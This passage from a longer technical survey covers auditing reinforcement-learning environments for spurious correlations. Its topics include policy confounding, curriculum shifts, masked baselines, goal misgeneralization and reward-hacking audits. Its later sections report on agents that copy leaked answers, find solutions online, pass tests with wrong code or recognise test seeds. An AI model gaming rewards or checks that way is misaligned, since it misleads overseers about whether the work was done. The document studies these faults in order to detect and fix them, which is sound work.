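| Discounting | Recalculate successful episodes' returns without discounting | The dependence on length disappears |
| Success or death ends the episode | Separate episodes by how they ended | The dependence weakens or changes sign |
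| A timer tracks progress | Condition on the time step | The timer adds nothing |
| A display records the reward | Change the displayed number | The reward stays the same |

The Ninja levels show what conditioning on the time step does. Take 500 episodes of the short level and 500 of the long one, with one row per time step, and add a timer and a score display that changes when the reward arrives. That makes 37,000 rows, 1,000 of them with a reward, and the reward's entropy is 0.179 bits. Each feature explains the following share of it:

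| | On its own | In addition to the time step |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 85% | 0% |
| Background colour | 1.5% | 15% |
| Score display | 100% | 15% |
| The agent touches the mushroom | 100% | 15% |

The timer's high score disappears because the timer only repeats the time step. But the background now looks as informative as the mushroom, because at step 24 it is black if the reward has arrived and blue if it hasn't.

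Comparing levels of equal length can rule out the background as a correlate of reward, provided that levels of the same length vary in colour. Unfortunately, it also rules out the mushroom. If the agent always takes the same number of steps in levels of a given length, the time step and level length already determine when the reward arrives, so no other feature can explain any more of the variation in reward.

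The auditor can avoid this by recording episodes in which the agent pauses at random. At any given step in levels of equal length, some agents will then have reached the mushroom and others won't, so touching it will again predict the reward. The score display will too, but the background still won't. To separate the score display from the mushroom, the auditor has to change the game. Moving the mushroom changes where the agent must go to earn the reward, but changing the displayed score does not.

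## Correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates

An agent that always plays the same way can create correlations between features that the generator made independent, so it helps to record some episodes with random pauses. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, it repeats the same sequences of situations, and features that are unrelated in the levels become correlated in its experience. The agent can then rely on one feature in place of another, which works until something pushes it off its usual route.

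### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze. The agent starts on the left, where it sees a green or purple signal. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other one, and loses 0.1 points for every step. It always sees its own position but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour.

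An agent that moves at random can end up at either goal after either signal. Reaching the green goal doesn't show whether it gains or loses a point, because that also depends on the signal. A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest route to the matching goal. From its first step, its position shows what the signal was, so it can reach the right goal every time without keeping the signal in memory.

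The formal definition compares two rewards. Policy π confounds the agent's view of its situation if, for some situation s and action a,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

Φ(s) is the part of the situation that the agent considers, such as its position alone. The left side is the reward when the agent got there by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter puts the agent there, regardless of what happened earlier. A trained agent at the green goal always earns 1 point. If an experimenter puts it there without looking at the signal, it is as likely to lose a point as to gain one. The definition also covers cases where the policy changes what the agent can predict about the next situation rather than about the reward.

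### What happened on the ice

To test whether agents forget the signal, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the original maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper route slide to the lower one, and vice versa. Over 10 runs, the average return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agents had committed to their routes. Agents that slid off their usual route could no longer pick the correct goal, even though they could also have crossed between the two routes in the original maze.

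In a second test, the researchers swapped the colour of the signal in an agent's record of its last 10 observations and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect near the end of the upper route, where the agent has to choose a goal. The effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, so the agent had learned to use the signal there and then stopped using it.

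Policy confounding doesn't require memory. In another maze, Diversion, the agent can see both its column and its row, but the best route stays in the top row. PPO agents learned to ignore the row and failed when a diversion sign forced them into the bottom row. The same mechanism can explain why the Sonic agents came to rely on the timer as a substitute for position.

DQN, an algorithm that trains on a store of past experience, did well in both versions of all three mazes tested. Its store held 100,000 steps from many earlier versions of the policy, including unskilled ones. With a store of only 10,000 steps, DQN also did worse on the ice.

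The researchers designed these tiny mazes to produce the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic tasks. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a similar failure in drone racing, where policies trained on one track effectively memorized a single trajectory, and adding a gate along it caused a crash. But an agent trained on only one track can also memorize the track itself, so policy confounding may not be the cause. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a related loop in language-model agents that keep records of past tasks. If an agent acts on a spurious correlation, it records the outcome and can later use that record as a reason to act on the correlation again.

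### What an audit of this maze would find

In the Frozen T-Maze, the generator sets the signal by a fair coin flip and never changes the layout, so an audit of the generator would correctly show that the two are unrelated. But late in training, a PPO agent learns from data in which its position and the signal match perfectly.

A rollout audit can see this, but only if it measures the right thing. Suppose an auditor records which goal the agent reached in each episode, the signal, and whether the agent gained or lost the final point. Suppose also that a random agent reaches each goal half the time, and that a partly trained agent reaches the correct one 90% of the time after either signal. The mutual information, in bits, is then:

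| | Random agent | Partly trained agent | Fully trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached and final reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal and goal reached | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Signal and final reward, given the goal reached | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first row is zero throughout, so an auditor who tests features one at a time against the final reward would find nothing with any of the three agents. For the random agent, the reward is the exclusive or of two independent features. The fully trained agent always succeeds, so its final reward never varies and carries no information about any feature.

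The second row shows the confound, which doesn't involve the reward. An auditor would find it by checking whether any recorded feature determines another, the same check that reveals the dependence between road lanes and water lanes in Leaper. If one feature determines another in the episodes but not in the generated levels, the agent's behaviour has created the dependence.

The third row shows why the agent can forget the signal without penalty. Once one knows which goal the agent reached, the signal adds a full bit of information for a random agent but none for a fully trained one. An auditor who recorded only the trained agent might make the same mistake as the agent and conclude that the signal is irrelevant in the later part of the maze.

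### Whose episodes to record

A rollout audit describes the levels and a particular policy together, so the choice of policy affects every number in it. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives figures that show how much. In Key2Door, an agent in a corridor has to fetch a key near the left end and then open a door at the right end. Opening the door is worth 1 point with the key and nothing without it. The figures compare five policies by how often the agent has the key when it reaches the last position before the door:

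| Chance of taking the best action | Visits without the key, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 168 |
| 60% | 69 |
| 70% | 18 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | fewer than 1 |

The visits without the key play the same role as distinguishing levels, since only they can separate "move right when next to the door" from "move right when next to the door with the key". The corridor is the same in every row, but these visits almost disappear as the agent improves. By the 3/n rule, an auditor recording the 80% policy would need about 1,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one without the key.

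Episodes from random agents are the best starting point for finding correlations that don't depend on skill. But they aren't neutral, since even the random agent in Key2Door has the key on 83% of its visits. In a game like CoinRun, a random agent would also die too early in most episodes to show much about the coin.

Scripted agents solve this problem, because the auditor can send them wherever there is little data. In the T-Maze, a script could walk to each goal after each signal, producing all four combinations equally often. If the simulator allows it, the auditor can also start an episode in the middle, for example next to the door without the key. This is the experiment that "do" refers to in the definition. However, scripts cover only the combinations that someone thought of.

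An auditor should save episodes from several points in training and compare them. Early episodes contain mistakes that no one had to script, and they show which features were useful for the agent to learn. Late episodes are closest to what an algorithm like PPO trains on at the end, so they show which features the agent can now ignore without losing reward. The T-Maze agents, for example, used the signal at 10,000 steps and ignored it at 100,000. For an algorithm like DQN, the auditor should sample the replay buffer instead of recording the latest policy, because the agent learns from the buffer.

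Adding random actions to a trained agent's episodes is an easy way to make them more varied, but it may not be enough. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones kept PPO agents from failing on the ice, but it didn't work in Key2Door. Suau's later figures suggest this is because, with two possible actions, half of the random ones are correct anyway. An otherwise perfect agent therefore still takes the best action 90% of the time and almost never reaches the door without the key.

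The auditor should also keep whole episodes. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when training uses segments cut from longer episodes, the missing part can create a spurious correlation between the segment and later rewards. For example, a T-Maze recording that began at the second step would leave out the signal, which is the only thing that explains why the agent took the upper route.

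### Whether the training method can prevent the habit

Suau argues that part of the remedy is already in common use. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make each action the agent took more or less likely in proportion to either its value Q or its advantage. Q is the expected return after taking the action, and the advantage is Q minus the average value V of the situation. Both give the same update when averaged over unlimited data, but they can behave differently in practice because each update uses a small batch.

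Suppose the network that estimates V looks only at the agent's position. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

where P is the share of visits to that position in which the agent is in exactly this situation and takes this action, and Q̃ is the average value of all the other combinations of situation and action there. The more common a combination is, the smaller its multiplier.

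For the Key2Door agent that takes the best action 90% of the time, moving right at the last position has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on these values reinforces moving right on nearly every visit and doesn't discourage it on the rare visits without the key. The advantages of moving right are 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so training on them barely reinforces the move when the agent has the key and strongly discourages it when the agent doesn't.

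In all three mazes, PPO agents trained on values failed when forced off their usual route, while those trained on advantages did well. This seems to contradict the earlier ice experiment, because standard PPO already uses advantages. Suau attributes the discrepancy to most PPO implementations normalizing the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in size between common and rare cases. When Suau turned normalization on, the agents trained on advantages failed too. Larger batches helped agents trained on values in two of the mazes but made little difference in the T-Maze.

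The experiments support the claim that normalization matters, but the reason is less certain. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept taking varied routes, while agents trained on values settled on one route per signal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied data rather than from the size of the updates. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and says that advantages don't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes. One line in a training configuration can affect whether an agent forms a habit, and an audit of the levels would give the same result either way.

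### When the curriculum changes the levels

In all of these examples, the levels stayed the same while the agent changed. Some training methods also change the levels in response to the agent, which creates a second gap between the generator and the training data. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the data at stage k of training as

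$$d_k(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_k}\big[d^{\,\pi_k}_{\theta}(s,a)\big]$$

Here p_k is the mix of levels at that stage, and the bracketed term is how often the current policy takes action a in situation s in level θ. In ordinary training, p_k is the generator's own mix and only the policy changes. Adaptive curricula, such as robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, also change p_k.

*DRED* measured how far this can go. Its agents searched for a goal in grid mazes and could see only the tiles near them. In the 512 training levels, green moss was more common near the goal and lava was more common far from it, so a good agent could follow the moss. This was a correlation that the designers wanted agents to use. The researchers recorded how often each type of tile appeared at each distance from the goal, then compared the levels that each method trained on with the original 512. A shift of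 zero means that the two match:

| Source of training levels | Shift | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| The 512 levels, equally often | 0 | 77% |
| The 512 levels, chosen by prioritized replay | 0.29 | 79% |
| ACCEL's random edits, starting from the 512 | 0.29 | 57% |
| Tiles placed at random | 0.42 | 49% |
| DRED | 0.11 | 95% |

DRED trains a model on the 512 levels to generate similar ones, and gradually mixes these in. The other methods that create levels place or change tiles at random, which weakens the link between moss and the goal. Agents trained by some of these methods did well on their own training levels but badly on the original ones, so they had learned a different task from the one the designers intended.

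Prioritized replay creates no levels, but repeating some levels more than others shifted the data as much as ACCEL's edits did. This shift did no visible harm, so the size of a shift alone doesn't show whether it matters. *DRED* adds a second check by comparing the agent's average score on the levels as weighted by the curriculum with its score on the original levels weighted equally. A large gap suggests that the agent has specialized in whatever the curriculum favoured.

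The same reweighting can change an exception rate. Suppose that 2 of 200 levels are distinguishing, a rate of 1%. If the curriculum replays each of those two 20 times as often as an ordinary level, they make up 17% of training. If it replays them a tenth as often as an ordinary level, they make up 0.1%. Selecting levels by regret is meant to produce the first outcome, but an auditor who looked only at the 200 levels would report 1% in both cases.

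Curricula can also alter the odds of something the agent can't see. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) describes a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level shows which. The generator makes the apple correct 70% of the time, but a correct apple is worth 3 points and a correct banana 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earns 3 points on average, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple. If the apple were correct more than 10/13 of the time (about 77%), it would be the better choice.

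Robust prioritized level replay made the share fluctuate during training, and its agents did worse than agents trained on randomly sampled levels. When the researchers held the share at 70% and let the curriculum control only the rooms, agents solved more complex levels. Their analysis implies that, as long as the curriculum includes every kind of level, such a shift changes the best policy only if the agent can't work out the hidden feature from what it has seen. But this result is about the best possible policy, and a shift in a visible feature can still affect which of two equally rewarded goals an agent learns.

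The direction of a shift can be hard to guess. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents to drive on tracks with invisible black ice. Prioritized replay gave its agents less ice than random sampling did, although a curriculum that looks for difficult levels might be expected to choose icy roads. The researchers suggest that clear tracks offer higher returns, so a mediocre driver has more regret on them.

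### Logging the levels used in training

An auditor can't reconstruct the levels from the generator and the curriculum's rules alone, because the agent also influences which levels come up. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two versions of an agent on generated physics puzzles with the same replay rule, but one version limited the size of its network's weights and predicted value differently. With these changes, the rule received different priority scores and the agent's episodes were shorter. The numbers of shapes, joints and thrusters in the puzzles changed little, but the researchers conclude that the same rule can produce different training data for different learners.

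The audit therefore needs a log of the levels the agent actually trained on. For levels straight from the generator, the seed and settings are enough. An edited level may have no seed, so the log has to store its full layout. The log should also record when each level appeared and how many time steps it supplied, so the auditor can calculate the dependence and the exception rate separately for each stage of training.

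Robust prioritized level replay doesn't train on the episodes it uses to estimate the agent's regret on new levels. A log of every level played would mix these episodes with the replayed ones and make the training data look closer to the generator's output than it was. The log should mark which episodes the algorithm used to update the agent.

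## Features that no one listed

An audit can only calculate statistics for features that someone has listed, such as the size of a maze or the position of the cheese. But in Procgen the agent's network receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. It can learn to respond to any pattern in them that correlates with reward, including patterns that no one would think to list.

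### Yellow, a line, or something else

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line could be anywhere, so an auditor who checked only positions would find no correlation with reward. An auditor who also recorded what each square contained would find that "yellow object" and "line" both matched the reward exactly, so no statistic could distinguish them. The agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to look for the colour.

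In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents seemed to follow a goal's colour rather than its shape. They first noticed a weakness in the original test, which had agents choose between a gem and a red line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent probably couldn't see the line. The generator's records would still show a line in every level. An auditor should therefore measure features in the image that the agent receives.

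The researchers then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line.

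The explanation they propose is about how computers store colour. Each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. Against a black background, the objects look like this in the two channels that matter:

| | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

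An agent that learned to find the line in the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. If the line is green, the same agent sees exactly the line it trained on and goes to it, which looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses the red channel does the opposite in both tests.

Some of the evidence supports this. The researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which shows up in only one channel. These should all have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, but they also split about evenly, and the researchers can't explain why.

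An auditor could easily think to list colour and shape, but probably not "bright in the green channel". Even if the list included that feature, the audit would give the same result for every agent, while the agents' choices differed with the random seed.

A few agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. If one agent in 500 behaves oddly in some way, an auditor who tests ten agents has about a 2% chance of finding such an agent among them, and would need to test about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

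### Hiding the screen

Instead of listing features, an auditor can take information away from the agent and see how much reward it still earns. The result is a masked-observation baseline, the score of an agent trained with all or part of its observation hidden. Cobbe and colleagues used the scores of their masked agents to set the bottom of the scoring scale for each Procgen game:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

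Here R is an agent's average return, R_min is the constant from the masked agent and R_max is the best achievable return. In five of the games, success is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any:

| | R_min, hard levels | R_min, easy levels | Where the reward is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 5 | At the far right |
| Maze | 4 | 5 | At a random spot |
| Ninja | 2 | 3.5 | At the end of the level |
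| Leaper | 1.5 | 3 | Beyond the last lane |
| Jumper | 1 | 3 | Above or below the start |

An agent that scores 5 in CoinRun while seeing only a blank image gets the coin in about half of all levels. Procgen's default agents have no memory, so one that receives the same blank image at every step can only choose its actions with fixed probabilities. Its best policy is probably to run right and jump often. An auditor can conclude from the score that something about the levels rewards this policy, but not whether it is the coin's position, the direction of travel or a shortage of obstacles.

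Easy or short levels also raise the score. On hard levels, the masked agent scores twice as much in Maze as in Ninja, even though the cheese in Maze is in a random place and the mushroom in Ninja is always at the end. Mazes can be as small as 3 by 3, and an agent can find the cheese in a small maze by wandering. In the 5-by-5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent moving at random reached a goal in 96 steps on average, with a time limit of 500. Difficulty probably also explains why the score in Jumper is three times as high on easy levels as on hard ones.

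A random agent is a useful baseline because it also benefits from easy levels. If the masked agent does better, it has learned to exploit some regularity. That regularity may only be in the controls, since 11 of the 15 actions do nothing in Maze and a masked agent can learn to avoid them. To test a suspected feature, the auditor can train a second masked agent on levels where that feature varies.

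Hiding part of the screen is more informative, as with the Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard. In CoinRun, an auditor could erase just the coin from the image during training. The agent would probably still earn nearly the full reward, since running right leads to the coin anyway, and that result would show that the levels don't require it to look for coins. The auditor has to name only the object that the agent should be using and doesn't need to list the cues that it might use instead.

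This wouldn't work for the yellow line, because erasing it removes both its colour and its shape. The agent would have to search blindly, and its score would drop even in a sound level. The auditor would have to remove only the colour, for instance by turning the screen grey, and would need to have thought of colour first.

### Where the method came from

Language researchers first used this method on sentence pairs. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. Guessing would get about a third of the labels right, but the classifier got 67%, according to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019). The people paid to write the second sentences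 tended to use certain words for each label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar patterns in sentences written by language models.

Models could also answer many questions about pictures without seeing the picture. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) extended the test to agents that move through a simulated house to answer questions about it. Models that received only the question outperformed or came close to most existing methods.

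In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested agents that follow written directions through photographs of real homes. When agents followed the correct route in training, an agent without vision succeeded 22.1% of the time in unfamiliar homes and the full agent 19.6%. When they followed their own choices in training instead, the full agent succeeded 21.8% of the time and the one without vision 13.9%.

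Their other experiments show that a masked score depends on how the questions were designed and how far the agent starts from its target. In one set of questions, a model that saw only the question was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. In another set, whose designers had randomized the scenes to prevent this, a model that saw only the question did no better than always giving the most common answer. Agents that knew only their own previous actions finished closer to the target than agents with all their inputs when they started 10 actions away, but farther from it when they started 50 actions away.

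Masked scores are comparable only if the agents have the same information. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) uses text-only baselines for questions about simulated homes, but also gives them the name of the room that contains the answer, so their scores can't be compared with those of earlier question-only models.

Data can contain unwanted cues even when the masked score is low. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with one code word in each sentence of a pair. Neither word predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it, much like the exclusive-or of two features. A model given one sentence does no better than chance, while a model given both can get every label right using only the code words.

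They found a milder case in real data. A classifier predicted 70.1% of labels correctly from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the first sentence, which should be nearly useless by itself. They conclude that listing every way a model could cheat is infeasible.

A high masked score also doesn't show that a model given the full input ignores the masked part. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited examples so that models with only part of the input got them wrong. Models with the full input still got most of them right, so they were using the rest of the input even though they could often have done without it.

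### Agents that do nothing

For language-model agents, the simplest masked baseline is an agent that ignores its task. τ-bench tests models as customer service agents, and some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem is smaller in the retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes 5 of 115. *MultiVerse* (2026) ran this check on its own benchmark, and its do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks.

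Zarov and colleagues found the same kind of fault in 16 of the environments they used to train their Avalon-M1 model. One task was to write an interpreter for a programming language. A program that printed "error" for every input received 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts got exactly that score. Many attempts with an identical score often mean that a constant answer scores well, so the researchers look for such clusters, which requires no list of features.

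Another environment asked for a program to tell valid inputs from invalid ones. If s is the share of valid inputs it accepts and t the share of invalid ones it rejects, the grader paid in proportion to s × t. Accepting everything gives 1 × 0 = 0, but flipping a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, a coin-flipper would have scored eight times as much as a partly working reference program. One of the fixes that the researchers list is to pay for

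$$J=s+t-1$$

which is zero on average for both strategies.

### Auditing a question generator

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simple features predict the answers to questions that a generator produces. The questions are about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to rules. A typical question is whether the system can ever get stuck. The researchers listed ten easily counted features of a net, such as the number of places, connections and starting tokens, and trained a linear model to predict the answers from them. The model's accuracy ranged from 4.8 points below a trivial baseline to 4 points above it.

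With 600 questions of each yes-or-no type, an accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a 4-point gain could be a weak cue or chance. A linear model would also miss many simple patterns, such as the answer being "yes" whenever the number of places is odd. The researchers limit their conclusion to the basic statistics they tested.

This appears to be the published check of a generator closest to the audit outlined at the start. The researchers listed features, sampled the generator's output and measured how well the features predicted the right answer. But they did not train a model on the questions to see whether it would learn a cue, or build questions in which a cue points to a wrong answer.

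Designers can also try to prevent the cues they anticipate. The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, makes logic problems with random strings for names, shuffles the order of the statements and the answer options, and randomly chooses which statement to alter when creating a false conclusion.

### Leaked answers

A task leaks its answer if the agent can find the answer without doing the work, for example in an error message or a leftover file. Copying the answer and working it out then earn the same reward, as running right and getting the coin do in CoinRun. An audit could easily miss the leak because the leaked text differs from task to task and doesn't predict the reward by itself. A match between the agent's answer and the leaked text does predict the reward, but an auditor would record matches only after suspecting a leak.

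Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training, but they discovered many types of fault only later, in rollouts, which are recorded attempts by agents in training. Every one to three days, they searched 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for suspicious actions and inspected the three best in each environment. They made 305 fixes in total across 114 environment repositories. Some repaired crashes or grading errors, but the most widespread problem was leaked answers, which affected 60 environments.

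Fixing one leak often led agents to another. After the researchers removed the solutions from the files of one coding environment, agents found them online in 24 of 66 attempts in a later audit. Those attempts averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Finding solutions online was strongly correlated with reward, but it was added to the list of features only because agents had already done it, and by then training had rewarded them for it.

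Trial runs can catch some of these faults earlier, though they miss shortcuts that the models in the trial don't find. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tests each task on several leading models before adding it, reviews the transcripts, and redesigns the task if they show an unintended shortcut.

### Searching for wrong answers that pass

Other audits look for faults in the reward itself, so they are closer to CoastRunners than to CoinRun. In many coding tasks, an agent earns its reward when its change to a program passes a set of tests, even if the tests miss a mistake. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared how each change behaved with how the correct solution behaved. One model found a passing change that behaved differently in 22.4% of 49 tasks,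 and a stronger model found one in 57.8% on average. The result depends on the model writing the changes as well as on the tests, just as the result of a rollout audit depends on the policy.

Rajan also examined 873 solutions from a dataset used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct solution in a case that the task described. A language model labeled 6.9% of the 873 as wrong, and other reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One wrong solution recognized the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers, so even a seed can be a usable feature if the agent can detect it.

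*Signed RL Environments* (2026) pairs each task with two honest solutions that must score 1 and a set of scripted cheats that must score 0. This catches a grader that accepts a known cheat, but someone has to list the cheats too.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) detects cheats without a list of them by checking each answer to a logic task on an equivalent version of the task. An answer that captures the general rule passes both checks, while one that exploits details of the original task passes only the first. Such shortcuts were uncommon on basic tasks but much more common on complex ones.

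An auditor could do something similar with levels, such as changing all the colours in a maze while keeping its layout. If a trained agent still navigates well but no longer goes to the reward, it was probably relying on colour. The auditor can run this test without knowing which colour or channel matters, but has to decide that colour shouldn't matter. For the yellow line, that depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things.

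## What a measured correlation says about the goal that is learned

An auditor measures correlations in training data in order to predict what goal an agent will learn from it. The case for doing so is an argument in four steps:

1. By the end of training, the agent earns a high reward on the training levels.
2. If the agent pursues a proxy goal, pursuing that goal must earn a high reward on those levels.
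3. The proxy must therefore correlate with the reward there.
4. A complete audit lists every feature that correlates with the reward, so the list includes the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training, but that such a proxy is "by no means sufficient", since the agent may learn the intended goal anyway. If they are right, an audit can list the proxies an agent might pursue but can't predict which of them it will pursue.

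### Gaps in the argument

The argument covers only agents that do well in training. An agent that has learned little may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to reward. Even a good agent can have habits that earn nothing, because training removes only those that reduce reward. If a CoinRun agent jumped whenever it saw a blue cloud, it would lose almost no reward, so the habit could survive.

Measuring correlations can also miss a goal that earns reward, if the goal depends on a feature that never varies or on features that matter only in combination. No one can list every feature available to an agent that sees raw pixels, so an audit that finds no correlated features is weak evidence that the environments don't reward an unintended goal.

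The argument also depends on an agent having one goal, but the CoinRun agent that ran through the permeable wall apparently had two proxies, "move right" in its actor and "reach the wall" in its critic. This is surprising because the critic's predictions guide the actor's training. But training episodes end at the coin, next to the wall, so the agent never gets past the wall in training and the two proxies never conflict.

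Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's prediction, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They interpret the maps cautiously because saws sometimes seemed to raise the predicted reward, and because the maps alone don't rule out that the coin matters somewhat. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

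### Equal correlations with different results

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlation alone determines what agents learn, in which case equal correlations would produce equal habits. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematical ones, where running code helps. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, whatever tools it used.

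In each training run, the researchers attached a cue to every question of one kind, factual or mathematical, and to none of the other. The cue had no bearing on whether a question needed a tool. Three cues, used on the factual questions, suggested searching: a line resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between tags, a format common in search-based systems. Three others, used on the mathematical questions, suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell.

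Each cue shared exactly 1 bit of information with the kind of question, so the two designs were equally unbalanced. An auditor who compared the cue only with the reward could easily miss the correlation, because the cue predicts which tool helps, not whether the model succeeds.

The researchers then gave the trained models test questions with and without the cue, and recorded how often they called the wrong tool. These are the search rates on two sets of mathematical problems, where searching is unnecessary:

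| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, but the code cues raised unneeded Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points. Some models trained without any cue showed increases as large.

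Yang and colleagues explain the difference by competence. During training, the model's accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. They suggest that a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool well. But the code cues might simply have been weaker, so the researchers swapped them, putting code cues on the factual questions and search cues on the mathematical ones. The largest increases in unneeded calls, in percentage points, were:

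| | Cue suggests the right tool for the task | Cue suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cue on factual questions | 39.2 | 3.5 |
| Cue on mathematical questions | 5.2 | 2.2 |

A strong habit formed only when the model was improving at the task and the cue's meaning fitted the tool. "Improving" is probably more accurate here than "competent". Training without a cue took the model's accuracy from 58% to 56% on the DeepMath test problems and from 25% to 55% on the factual test questions. The model ended up about equally good at both, but training had changed its behaviour much more on the factual questions.

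The study has only one task of each kind and one 30-step training run per condition, so some other difference between searching and coding could explain the result. It still shows that an imbalance of the same size can have a large effect or almost none.

The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation, using the answer-tag cue. When all the questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% of them were factual, 11.7 at 80%, zero at 70% and 1.4 at 60%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, but its position is uncertain because they did only one run per setting.

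An auditor would see no such threshold. If half of all questions have the cue and the two kinds are equally common, the cue and the kind of question share 0.28 bits at 80%, 0.12 at 70% and 0.03 at 60%. With 1,000 questions, a significance test would flag all three, because even 0.03 bits would be far more than chance is likely to produce.

The habit persisted when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions, even though 10% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal in the cheese mazes. The exceptions here were probably milder. In the 80% setting, the model's accuracy on mathematical problems was only 2 to 4 points lower with the cue than without it, because a model can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly.

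Finally, the researchers had another language model judge every tool call, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Searches on mathematical problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. The training questions were the same as before, and the cue still appeared only on factual ones, so an audit of the questions would have given the same numbers for the model that learned the habit and the one that didn't.

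### When the weaker correlation wins

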